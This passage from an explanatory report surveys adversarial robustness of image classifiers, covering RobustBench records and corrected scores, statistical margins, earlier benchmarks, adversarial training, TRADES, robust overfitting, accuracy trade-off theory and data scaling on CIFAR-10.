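| *MeanSparse*, clean accuracy | 93.60% | 95.51% | 75.13% | 78.80% |

The corrections to *MeanSparse* range from 2.18 to 3.20 points. On both CIFAR datasets under l-infinity, they came from running AutoAttack's gradient attacks with backward pass differentiable approximation, which replaces an operation that is hard to differentiate with a smoother one when computing gradients. AutoAttack had not raised a warning for any *MeanSparse* entry on these two leaderboards.

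The corrected figures also turn the method's apparent gains into losses. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 entries both modify the networks that now lead those boards, and both score lower than the originals. A third *MeanSparse* entry modifies a network with 71.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *MeanSparse* originally reported that the change raised robust accuracy to 72.08%, a record at the time, but the best known figure for the modified network is 68.94%.

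Bunzel calls *MeanSparse* the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%. This is correct for the AutoAttack column, but a stronger attack has shown that the model's true robust accuracy is at least two points lower. Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% is a better figure to quote as the leaderboard record.

### The rise since 2018

The venue column on RobustBench shows when each model appeared, so the record can be followed over time. For each year, the table gives the highest best known accuracy, in percent, among models dated to that year or earlier.

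| Up to the end of | CIFAR-10, l-infinity | CIFAR-10, l2 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 59.53 | 69.24 | 28.42 | 29.22 |
| 2020 | 65.87 | 80.53 | 36.88 | 38.14 |
| 2021 | 66.56 | 82.32 | 36.88 | 38.14 |
| 2022 | 66.56 | 82.32 | 36.88 | 47.60 |
| 2023 | 71.07 | 84.97 | 42.66 | 59.68 |
| 2024 | 73.71 | 84.97 | 42.66 | 59.68 |

These are current measurements of old models, so the series leaves out records that people believed until later attacks overturned them. It starts with the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, presented at a conference in 2018.

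On CIFAR-10 under l-infinity, the record rose by almost 30 points in six years. Nearly 22 of those points came by the end of 2020, and about eight came over the next four years. No 2022 model set a record on any of the CIFAR boards. The ImageNet record, by contrast, rose by more than 21 points in 2022 and 2023. On three of the four boards, no 2024 model beat the best 2023 model.

The pattern is different among CIFAR-10 models without a tick for extra data. Their record was 57.14% in 2020, almost nine points behind the overall record. It rose to 66.10% in 2021 with a model trained on 100 million synthetic images. Since 2023, the overall record holders have had no tick.

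### How much of a gap is chance

A test set is a sample. Another 10,000 pictures of the same kinds of objects would give a slightly different score, even with the same model and attack. The usual size of this difference is the standard error:

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

Here p is the robust accuracy as a fraction and n is the number of images. For the CIFAR-10 leader, p is 0.7371 and n is 10,000, so the standard error is 0.0044, or 0.44 points. About 95% of the time, a score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the value an unlimited supply of similar images would give.

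| Images | Robust accuracy | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (CIFAR-10) | 73.71% | 0.44 points | ±0.9 points |
| 5,000 (ImageNet) | 59.68% | 0.69 points | ±1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 70% | 1.45 points | ±2.8 points |

The last row matters because many papers attack only 1,000 images to save computing time. If such a test gives 70%, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 73%, a range that covers most of the progress on CIFAR-10 since 2021.

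If two models were tested on separate samples, the standard error of the gap between them would be √2 times that of a single model's score, or about 0.62 points for the leading CIFAR-10 models and 0.98 for the leading ImageNet models. By this standard, the gaps on CIFAR-10 between first and second place (0.61 points) and between fourth and fifth (0.38 points) could easily be chance, but the 2.12-point gap between first and third is too large for that. The top five ImageNet models are within 1.2 points of each other.

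The models on a RobustBench board are all tested on the same images, which makes comparisons between them more precise than if each were tested on a different sample. The gap in accuracy between two models depends only on the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong, so images that are easy or hard for every model don't affect it.

Suppose, for example, that the top two CIFAR-10 models disagree on 401 images under attack, with only the leader correct on 231 and only the runner-up correct on the other 170. The leader is ahead by 61 images, or 0.61 points. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the typical lead by chance would be √401, or about 20 images. The actual lead is three times that, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. If the models instead disagreed on 2,001 images, the typical lead by chance would be about 45 images, and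 a lead of 61 would be weak evidence that the leader is better.

The leaderboard does not show how many images the two models disagree on, but anyone can count them by downloading both models and attacking them. The number is probably relatively small because the runner-up is a modified copy of the leader.

Even this more precise comparison doesn't show which of the top two ImageNet models is more robust. Their scores of 59.68% and 59.56% correspond to 2,984 and 2,978 images out of 5,000. A six-image lead would be statistically significant only if the models' results differed on fewer than about ten images, which is implausible for two networks trained by different groups. Croce and colleagues also warn that ImageNet scores, including clean accuracy, can vary slightly with the software version.

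Scores are uncertain for two reasons besides sampling error. Researchers have used the same CIFAR-10 test images for years and may have settled on designs that happen to work well on those images. A score can also be too high because the attack was too weak, and testing on more images would not fix that. The corrections to *MeanSparse*'s scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet were each about five times the standard error.

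### Earlier benchmarks

Several groups had tried to track robustness before RobustBench, with different choices about who attacks and which models to include. Mądry's group released one adversarially trained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and one for CIFAR-10, and challenged others to attack them. Its tables ranked the attacks on each network by how far they lowered its accuracy. This put both networks under close scrutiny, which is one reason their scores are credible. But it gave no information about other defences, and Croce and colleagues suspect that some later attacks were overfitted to the few models that everyone tested.

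Competitions at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, compared many defences in 2017 and 2018. They had fixed deadlines, so their results show only the best entries at the time.

The website robust-ml.org collected published robustness claims and outside attempts to refute them, but ran no standard attack of its own. An expert's evaluation of a defence could be more reliable than any automatic test, but such evaluations were too rare to keep the site up to date. The site listed claims that nobody had examined alongside claims that had survived serious attacks.

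Other benchmarks ran their own tests but made them too easy. DEEPSEC, which tried many combinations of attacks and defences, averaged accuracy over the attacks instead of counting the worst case. To see why this misleads, suppose that two attacks each fool a model on a different 40% of the images. Average accuracy is 60%, but an attacker who can use both reduces it to 20%. DEEPSEC also tested defences under threat models they had not been trained for, and with excessively large perturbations.

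The RayS leaderboard tested models with a single attack, which uses only a model's final answer and not its scores or gradients. Because the leaderboard relied on one attack with so little information, its robust accuracies tended to be too high, even compared with those in the original papers.

The ARES benchmark, from researchers at Tsinghua University, ran many common attacks. Its first version covered only three CIFAR-10 defences under l-infinity and two under l2, and Croce and colleagues objected that it left out some of the strongest defences and attacks. In a few cases it measured higher robustness than the defence's designers had claimed. It also had no rules about which kinds of model to accept. RobustBench combined the standard test used in benchmarks like ARES with the outside evaluations used by robust-ml.org.

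### Papers with Code and copied tables

For many readers, the most familiar source of records was Papers with Code, a free website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked results on thousands of tasks. Its owner, Meta, closed it in July 2025. Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026) reports that 9,327 leaderboards were lost and that the old address now leads to Trending Papers, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Codesota presents itself as a successor, so it has an interest in stressing the loss. According to Coursera, the data remain publicly available, and Bunzel's 2026 comparison takes its figures on ordinary classifiers from the old tables.

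Trending Papers is a feed of popular research and does not rank results. In May 2026, Niels Rogge of Hugging Face published *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, which announced a revival of the original idea at a new address. Rogge, posting as nielz_r on Hacker News, wrote that AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and that he checked the results himself. His early examples were mostly language models, object detection and speech recognition.

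A number copied correctly from a paper into a general tracker can still mislead, because robust accuracy depends on the attack. The highest figure in the "Attack: AutoAttack" column of HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10* is 82.6%, almost nine points above the RobustBench record. It belongs to Stochastic-LWTA, a network that RobustBench's rules would exclude and that uses randomness when it classifies images. The table does not show the epsilon or whether the evaluation averaged over that randomness, so the 82.6% cannot count as a record.

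A second table, HyperAI's *Adversarial Defense On Cifar 10*, lists the same type and size of network with an accuracy of 84.3% and no robust accuracy. The first table lists its clean accuracy as 92.26%. Some names in the second table begin with "Ours", which suggests that someone copied the rows from a paper's own results. The second table also includes a defence that cleans images before classification (71.68%) and a classifier based on an image-generating model (75.67%). Methods like these often involve randomness or long calculations, so they may have been tested with very different attacks from those used for the rows around them.

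Some reported numbers cannot be robust accuracies. Wizwand lists a "Final Auto-Attack Accuracy" of 98.5% on CIFAR-100 for a method called Cutout. A model's robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy, and the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 in the Papers with Code tables that Bunzel used is 96.08%. The figure presumably measures something else, such as how often an attack succeeds.

Other tables list correct scores but are out of date. Codesota's *Adversarial Robustness* page names RobustBench as its standard and ranks three CIFAR-10 models, with 71.1%, 70.7% and 66.1% robust accuracy. It dates all three to 2026, although their names show that two are from 2023 and one is from 2021. An older copy of the RobustBench table, on the website of Carlini, a security researcher who co-developed the attacks on obfuscated gradients, has the same model in first place. Codesota's list therefore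 matches the leaderboard before the network of Bartoldson and colleagues joined it, and its top score is 2.6 points below the 2026 record.

### What RobustBench leaves out

RobustBench is also dated. In July 2026, Bunzel found that no robust model on the CIFAR-10 boards was dated later than 2024, and the newest ImageNet entry is from September 2024. When Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, checked the RobustBench code, the last change was five months old, from 31 March 2025.

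A flat line after 2024 is therefore not evidence that robustness has stopped improving, since researchers may have stopped submitting models or the organisers may have stopped adding them. The leaderboard remains useful for comparing models up to 2024, but a claim about the best model of 2026 also needs evidence from newer papers.

Older results are missing as well. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) describes adversarial training of networks with up to one billion weights, about five times the previous maximum, but none of those networks appears in RobustBench's ImageNet table. The leaderboard depends largely on submissions, so a strong model can be absent because nobody entered it.

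The ranking also doesn't adjust for small differences between entries. Seven models on the CIFAR-10 l-infinity board were tested at an epsilon of 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255, a slightly easier test. Each board uses a single epsilon, so it doesn't show how quickly a model's accuracy falls as larger changes to the image are allowed.

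## Adversarial training and its cost in ordinary accuracy

The models on RobustBench get most of their robustness from adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images altered to fool it. This takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting network usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images than an ordinary one does. Researchers disagree about whether those extra mistakes are unavoidable or a result of current methods.

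### The min-max objective

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss J that any permitted perturbation δ can cause:

min over θ of: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the defender solves the outer minimisation. If the maximum loss on an image is low enough, no permitted change can make the network misclassify it. In practice, training uses the worst perturbation that PGD finds, which may not be the worst one permitted, so a low training loss does not prove robustness.

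One training step on CIFAR-10 goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images, often 128, and add a random perturbation within 8/255 to each.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on every image. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255; ten steps are now common.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.

The next batch needs a fresh attack because the weights have changed.

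Step 3 treats the attacked images as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the perturbation maximises it exactly. Under those conditions, a small shift in the perturbation has no first-order effect on the loss, so the gradient at the worst perturbation is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training.

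Most of the compute in adversarial training goes to the attack. An ordinary training step runs the network forwards once to get the loss and backwards once to get the gradient. Each PGD step also needs a forward and a backward pass, so ten attack steps and one weight update take eleven pairs of passes instead of one. The attack passes take somewhat less compute because they need gradients only for the pixels. Bartoldson and colleagues put the total at nine times the compute of an ordinary step.

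Training on the one-step fast gradient sign method would avoid most of this computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that it fails at large epsilons. The network learns to resist only the narrow set of perturbations that the one-step attack produces and has no robustness against PGD. Newer one-step methods start from random noise or from a perturbation saved from an earlier batch or pass through the data. *Adversarial Training*, a 2024 survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, still lists "catastrophic overfitting", the sudden loss of robustness that can occur in one-step training, among the main open problems.

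Network size also affects how well adversarial training works. An ordinary classifier only has to put each training image on the right side of its decision boundary, but a robust one has to keep the boundary outside a small box around each image, which requires a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although they could learn to classify unaltered images well with ordinary training.

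"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reported that a large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. AutoAttack later lowered the published model's robust accuracy to 44.04%. The first widely accepted defence therefore gained about 44 points of robust accuracy and lost about eight points of clean accuracy.

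### Splitting the error: TRADES

The min-max objective gives no way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They started from the fact that an image can fail under attack in two ways:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. Boundary error is the share of images that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted change to push them across. Mądry and colleagues' network had a natural error of 12.70% and, under 20 steps of PGD, a boundary error of 40.26%, which add up to a robust error of 52.96%. About three quarters of the images it got wrong under attack were therefore ones it had classified correctly before.

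Neither natural error nor boundary error can serve directly as a training loss. Both are counts, which stay constant under most tiny changes to the weights and then jump, so their gradients are useless. Zhang and colleagues replaced natural error with the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image, and boundary error with the largest change in the network's output that a permitted perturbation can cause. If that change is small, a perturbation can move an image across the decision boundary only if the network was already nearly undecided about it.

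The resulting method is called TRADES. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes its loss in the form common in practice:

TRADES loss = cross-entropy(p(x), y) + β × max over δ of KL( p(x + δ) ‖ p(x) )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such lists, KL(q ‖ p), is the sum over all classes of q × ln(q / p). It is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight β sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

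Suppose that two networks each see a picture of a horse and have only two classes to choose from, "horse" and "deer".

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "horse", unaltered image | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Probability of "horse", worst permitted change | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Cross-entropy on the unaltered image | 0.051 | 0.223 |
| KL divergence | 1.145 | 0.061 |
| TRADES loss, β = 0.1 | 0.166 | 0.229 |
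| TRADES loss, β = 1 | 1.196 | 0.284 |
| TRADES loss, β = 6 | 6.921 | 0.589 |

Network A classifies the unaltered picture with more confidence than network B, but an attack changes its output to "deer", while network B's output remains "horse". Network A has the lower loss when β is 0.1, but network B does when β is above about 0.16, and the difference grows as β increases.

The second term does not involve the correct label, so training can also use unlabelled images. But a network that gives the same probabilities for every image has a divergence of zero, so a very large β favours networks that barely distinguish between images.

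Zhang and colleagues also adjust the attack slightly, starting PGD from the image plus faint random noise. On the unaltered image the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD could not move.

They trained a fairly small network on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and tested it with 20 steps of PGD at an epsilon of 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
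|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

As β rises, robust accuracy improves less for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 adds 15 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points. Raising it from 2 to 5 reduces clean accuracy by about the same amount but adds only 2.4 points of robust accuracy.

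With a larger network and β at 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was almost ten points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network under the same attack, with natural error 2.4 points higher and boundary error 12 points lower. TRADES is still used, and Bartoldson and colleagues trained their record-holding CIFAR-10 model with it, at a β of 5. But the loss function explains less of the nearly ten-point gain in robust accuracy than it first appeared to.

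### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that continuing adversarial training for too long can reduce robust accuracy on new images. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% soon after the hundredth pass through the training set, when the training schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates. It then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. By contrast, practitioners usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images tends to keep improving even after the network has fitted the training set perfectly.

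They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The figures are robust accuracies under PGD:

| Dataset | Norm and epsilon | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | l2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
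| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the version of the network with the best robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues did this with plain PGD training, using the same architecture and attack as the TRADES experiments, and got 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. The TRADES result had also come from an early version of the network. When they reran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES over the 2017 method therefore came from stopping training early.

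Choosing the best version of a model by its test score slightly inflates the result, because the test images have influenced the choice. Rice and colleagues avoided this by setting aside 1,000 training images and using them to choose when to stop training. With this method, a smaller network scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% when they chose by test score.

On that smaller network, other common remedies for overfitting (penalising large weights, masking out patches of the training images and blending pairs of images) all gave lower robust accuracy at the end of training than early stopping did. Making the updates shrink more gradually only smoothed the robust accuracy curve and lowered its peak. Larger networks reached higher peaks, but their robust accuracy still fell afterwards. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 extra unlabelled images gave a clear improvement, raising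 robust accuracy to 59.8%.

The success of extra images suggests that the networks were memorising. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports figures that fit this explanation. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had about 93% robust accuracy on its training images and 43.5% on the test images. For TRADES with a β of 6, adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. For plain PGD training, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but did not improve robustness.

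Newer recipes usually include weight averaging. Alongside the weights w that training adjusts, the software keeps a running average a, which it updates after every step:

a ← 0.995 × a + 0.005 × w

Researchers test and publish the averaged network. With these numbers, each step's influence halves after about 138 further steps, so the average smooths out the jumps between individual updates. Bartoldson and colleagues used this setting, along with label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct class. They also used so many synthetic images that most of the networks in their scaling experiments saw each one only once, which left little opportunity to memorise them.

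### A task where robustness must cost accuracy

The losses in the β table come from one network and one training method, and a better method might avoid them. But in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification task in which no method can avoid such losses, even with unlimited data and computing power.

In this task, each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its first feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each of which is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted towards y by a very small amount η.

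With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01 while the shift stays at 0.03, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. To maximize accuracy, a classifier should use the weak features and ignore the first one.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move each weak feature against the label, turning a shift of +0.03 into −0.03. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the opposite label, and their average indicates the wrong label about 99.9% of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

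No classifier can combine the advantages of both. Suppose that one has 99% clean accuracy, and call an example "conflicted" if its first feature disagrees with its label. Conflicted examples make up 5% of the data. Even if all of the classifier's errors (1% of the data) fall on them, it follows the first feature on only a fifth of the conflicted examples and the weak features on the rest. The attack makes the other 95% of examples look conflicted. The classifier needs to follow the first feature to get these right, but does so only a fifth of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. In general, if the first feature is right with probability p and clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

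robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

A clean accuracy of 96% allows at most 76% robust accuracy, and a clean accuracy of 95% allows 95%.

The proof shows that such tasks exist, but Tsipras and colleagues have only indirect evidence that CIFAR-10 is one of them. In simple classifiers of handwritten digits, they found that ordinary training gives weight to many pixels that are only faintly related to the label, and that adversarial training drops them. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it when they used the full datasets. This would happen if ordinary networks learn to use weak, fragile features once they have enough data to find them, but it would also happen if robust networks need more data than they had been given.

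Tsipras and colleagues anticipated the objection that people seem to be both accurate and robust. They replied that people score lower than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore.

### Images of different classes are far apart

A trade-off of this kind requires the classes to overlap or nearly touch. Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example, a line divided into alternating strips of two classes, each strip as wide as epsilon. The perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%.

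Yang and colleagues checked whether real images are packed this closely. For every CIFAR-10 training image, they found the nearest training image of a different class under the l-infinity norm. The smallest such distance was 0.212, or about 54 brightness steps out of 255, and the smallest from a test image to a training image of another class was 0.220. With an epsilon of 8/255, an attacker can turn two images into the same picture only if they are within 16 steps of each other, and even the closest pair from different classes is more than three times that far apart.

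It follows that an accurate and robust classifier exists. One such classifier measures the distance from an image to each class, meaning the set of all images that belong to it, and picks the nearest class. An unaltered horse is at distance 0 from the horses and at least 54 from everything else. After an attack of 8 steps, it is at most 8 from the horses and at least 46 from everything else, so the classifier still answers "horse". The same reasoning works for any attack of fewer than 27 steps.

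Nobody could build this classifier, because it needs to know every image that belongs to each class. If it had only the training images, it could misclassify a new picture of a horse, which may be nearer to some truck in the training set than to any horse. Distances under l-infinity also tend to be large, since a big difference in one pixel value is enough, so even two photographs of different horses will usually be far apart. The gap between classes therefore rules out the kind of overlap that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, at least among the images in the dataset, but helps little in classifying a new image.

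Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole classes while their measurements concern finite samples. They also didn't measure CIFAR-100 or the full ImageNet. On a subset of ImageNet's classes, the smallest distance between classes was 0.180 after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images. The full ImageNet, which includes 120 dog breeds, could contain closer pairs. Separation also doesn't guarantee that a person would give every attacked image its original label, which affects the highest achievable score.

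The two results are compatible, because Tsipras and colleagues proved that some tasks force a trade-off, and Yang and colleagues gave good reason to think that CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is not one of them. Neither result shows how much data or computation it would take to find a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues cite theoretical examples in which such a classifier exists, but finding it takes many more training examples, or far more computation, than finding an ordinary one.

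Their own experiments suggest that the main difficulty is generalisation, because the adversarially trained networks failed to carry their robustness over from training images to test images. Adversarial training did make a network's output change more slowly around each image. By their measure of how fast the output can change, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 426, one trained with PGD 26, and one trained with TRADES 13. More recently, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* proposes that part of the trade-off comes from the network's final layer, whose sensitivity helps it tell similar classes apart but also amplifies an attacker's changes.

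### How much accuracy robust models lose in practice

Papers on robustness usually report a model's clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary model would achieve. In VanillaBench, Bunzel made the comparison for all 186 defended models on RobustBench's main leaderboards. The fairest version compares each model with an ordinary network of the same architecture. The gaps are averages, in percentage points of clean accuracy:

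| | CIFAR-10, l-infinity | CIFAR-10, l2 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust models | 98 | 20 | 38 | 30 |
| Their mean clean accuracy | 87.49% | 91.79% | 66.61% | 73.12% |
| Gap to the same or a similar architecture | −7.59 | −3.50 | −17.47 | −8.52 |
| Gap, exact matches only | −7.92 | −4.04 | −13.96 | −8.52 |
| Number of exact matches | 41 | 9 | 10 | 30 |
| Gap to the best ordinary model | −12.01 | −7.71 | −29.47 | −17.88 |

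These numbers come from the benchmark's tables, which some of its figure captions contradict. For example, according to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy above 64%.

Bunzel matched 184 of the 186 models to an ordinary network, but 94 of these matches use a related design because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact one. The approximation makes little difference on CIFAR-10, and every match on ImageNet is exact.

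The CIFAR-100 gap looks too large. Bunzel puts the top CIFAR-100 model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its approximate match. That implies the match has 95.34% clean accuracy, exactly the figure the benchmark uses for the same architecture on CIFAR-10. A closely related network reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-100 comparison seems to use a CIFAR-10 score by mistake. The average gap of 14 points for exact matches is more reliable, although it covers only ten models.

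Differences other than adversarial training also affect the accuracy gap between two published models. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the l-infinity group were trained on extra data, which probably makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. In two cases, the robust model had higher ordinary accuracy than the ordinary model it was matched with, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under l2 and 0.39 on ImageNet. Differences in training recipe could easily account for margins that small.

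The averages include many old models, and newer ones lose less clean accuracy. The mean clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 87.14% for 2018 models to 91.42% for 2024 models. On ImageNet it rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. Even so, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under l-infinity average 5.85 points lower in clean accuracy than the best ordinary model, and the ten most robust ImageNet models average 13.06 points lower.

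Clean and robust accuracy have risen together. Bartoldson and colleagues' network is about six points more accurate on clean images than the 2017 network and almost 30 points more robust. For a given network and training set, raising β still trades one accuracy for the other. But more data, larger networks and better training have improved both, which suggests that most of the loss of clean accuracy in 2017 was not inherent in the task.

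### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

It is also possible to recover clean accuracy without training anything. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combined a finished robust network with a finished ordinary one by taking a weighted average of their probabilities:

mixed probability = (1 − α) × ordinary + α × robust

The method works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Ordinary networks, by contrast, can be almost certain of a wrong answer when attacked.

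Suppose that α, the robust network's weight in the mixture, is 0.75 and an unaltered picture shows a cat. The robust network misclassifies it, giving "dog" a probability of 0.5 and "cat" 0.4. The ordinary network gives "cat" a probability of 1. The mixture gives "cat" 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55 and "dog" 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, so it classifies the picture correctly.

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a different cat so that the ordinary network gives "dog" a probability of 1. The robust network gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.2. The mixture gives "cat" 0.525 and "dog" 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, so it classifies the picture as a cat, as the robust network does.

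When the ordinary network is completely wrong, the mixture is correct only if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for the wrong one by more than (1 − α)/α. With α at 0.75, the required lead is one third. With α below one half, the required lead is more than 1, which is impossible, so the mixture would have no robustness.

Bai and colleagues improved on the plain average by adjusting the two networks' confidence. They assign a probability of 1 to the ordinary network's first choice. This gives an attacker little extra help, since the ordinary network is already almost certain of its mistakes under attack. They then pass the robust network's class scores through a formula with three adjustable numbers, which raises its confidence when one class is clearly ahead and lowers it when two are close. To set those numbers, they first run an attack on 1,000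 images, which takes one to three hours on a single graphics processor. Finding good values then takes under ten seconds on a laptop.

The next table compares the mixtures with the RobustBench leaders by best known accuracy:

| | Mixture, clean | Mixture, robust | Leader, clean | Leader, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 95.19% | 69.71% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.08% | 41.80% | 75.22% | 42.67% |
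| ImageNet | 81.48% | 58.50% | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The mixture gains the most clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, where robust models lose the most. Bai and colleagues report that it is 7.86 points more accurate on clean images than the best single robust network of the time, while its robust accuracy is 0.87 points lower. The mixture therefore recovers most of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training on that dataset, with almost no loss of measured robustness. It gains less on CIFAR-10, where ordinary and robust networks are closer in clean accuracy.

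The robust figures may be too high, because forcing the ordinary network's output to complete certainty makes its gradient zero almost everywhere, a well-known cause of gradient masking. Bai and colleagues knew this and strengthened AutoAttack with attacks that work around the missing gradient, so their scores are much more credible than scores from plain AutoAttack. But they designed both the defence and these attacks, and a better attack on the mixture could still lower its scores. Using the mixture also requires running two large networks on every image.

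## More data, better synthetic images and larger models on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 has risen by almost 30 points since the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. Better training settings account for part of the gain, but most came from training larger networks on more images, including synthetic ones.

### Why robust learning takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, constructed a task in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier but not a robust one. Suppose each example has 10,000 values and belongs to one of two classes. Every value averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner has to estimate this pattern from labelled examples.

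A simple learner takes one example, flips its signs if it comes from the −1 class, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. This classifier labels more than 99.9% of new examples correctly, because the noise mostly cancels in a sum of 10,000 terms. An attacker who can change each value by 0.25 pushes every value against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 0.25 times the summed sizes of the weights. The weights are mostly noise copied from the one training example, so their average size is about 4, although the useful part is only 1. The attack therefore lowers the score by about 10,200, which cancels a typical lead of 10,000, and the classifier does no better than chance. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights, so the attack lowers the score by only about 5,400 and robust accuracy rises above 99%.

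The gap widens as examples get more values. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow with the number of values d, at a rate that keeps one example sufficient for ordinary accuracy. The number of examples needed for robustness then grows in proportion to

ε² × √d

so 100 times as many values require ten times as many examples. They also proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε² × √d / ln d examples, any method has an expected robust error of almost 50%.

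The number of extra training examples needed for robustness depends on the data. In a second task, every value is exactly +1 or −1 before the attack. A classifier can remove small changes by first rounding each value to +1 or −1, so one example is enough again. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may be why networks became robust on them much sooner. Photographs have many intermediate shades, and Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 might be too few to train a standard network robustly.

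### Real images without labels

More training images are easy to find, but labelling them is slow. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most of the extra examples in the task above do not need labels. A learner needs only enough labels to train an accurate ordinary classifier, which can then label the rest.

They applied the same idea to CIFAR-10 in three steps:

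1. Train an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled images.
2. Use it to label 500,000 further images.
3. Train a new network on both sets with TRADES.

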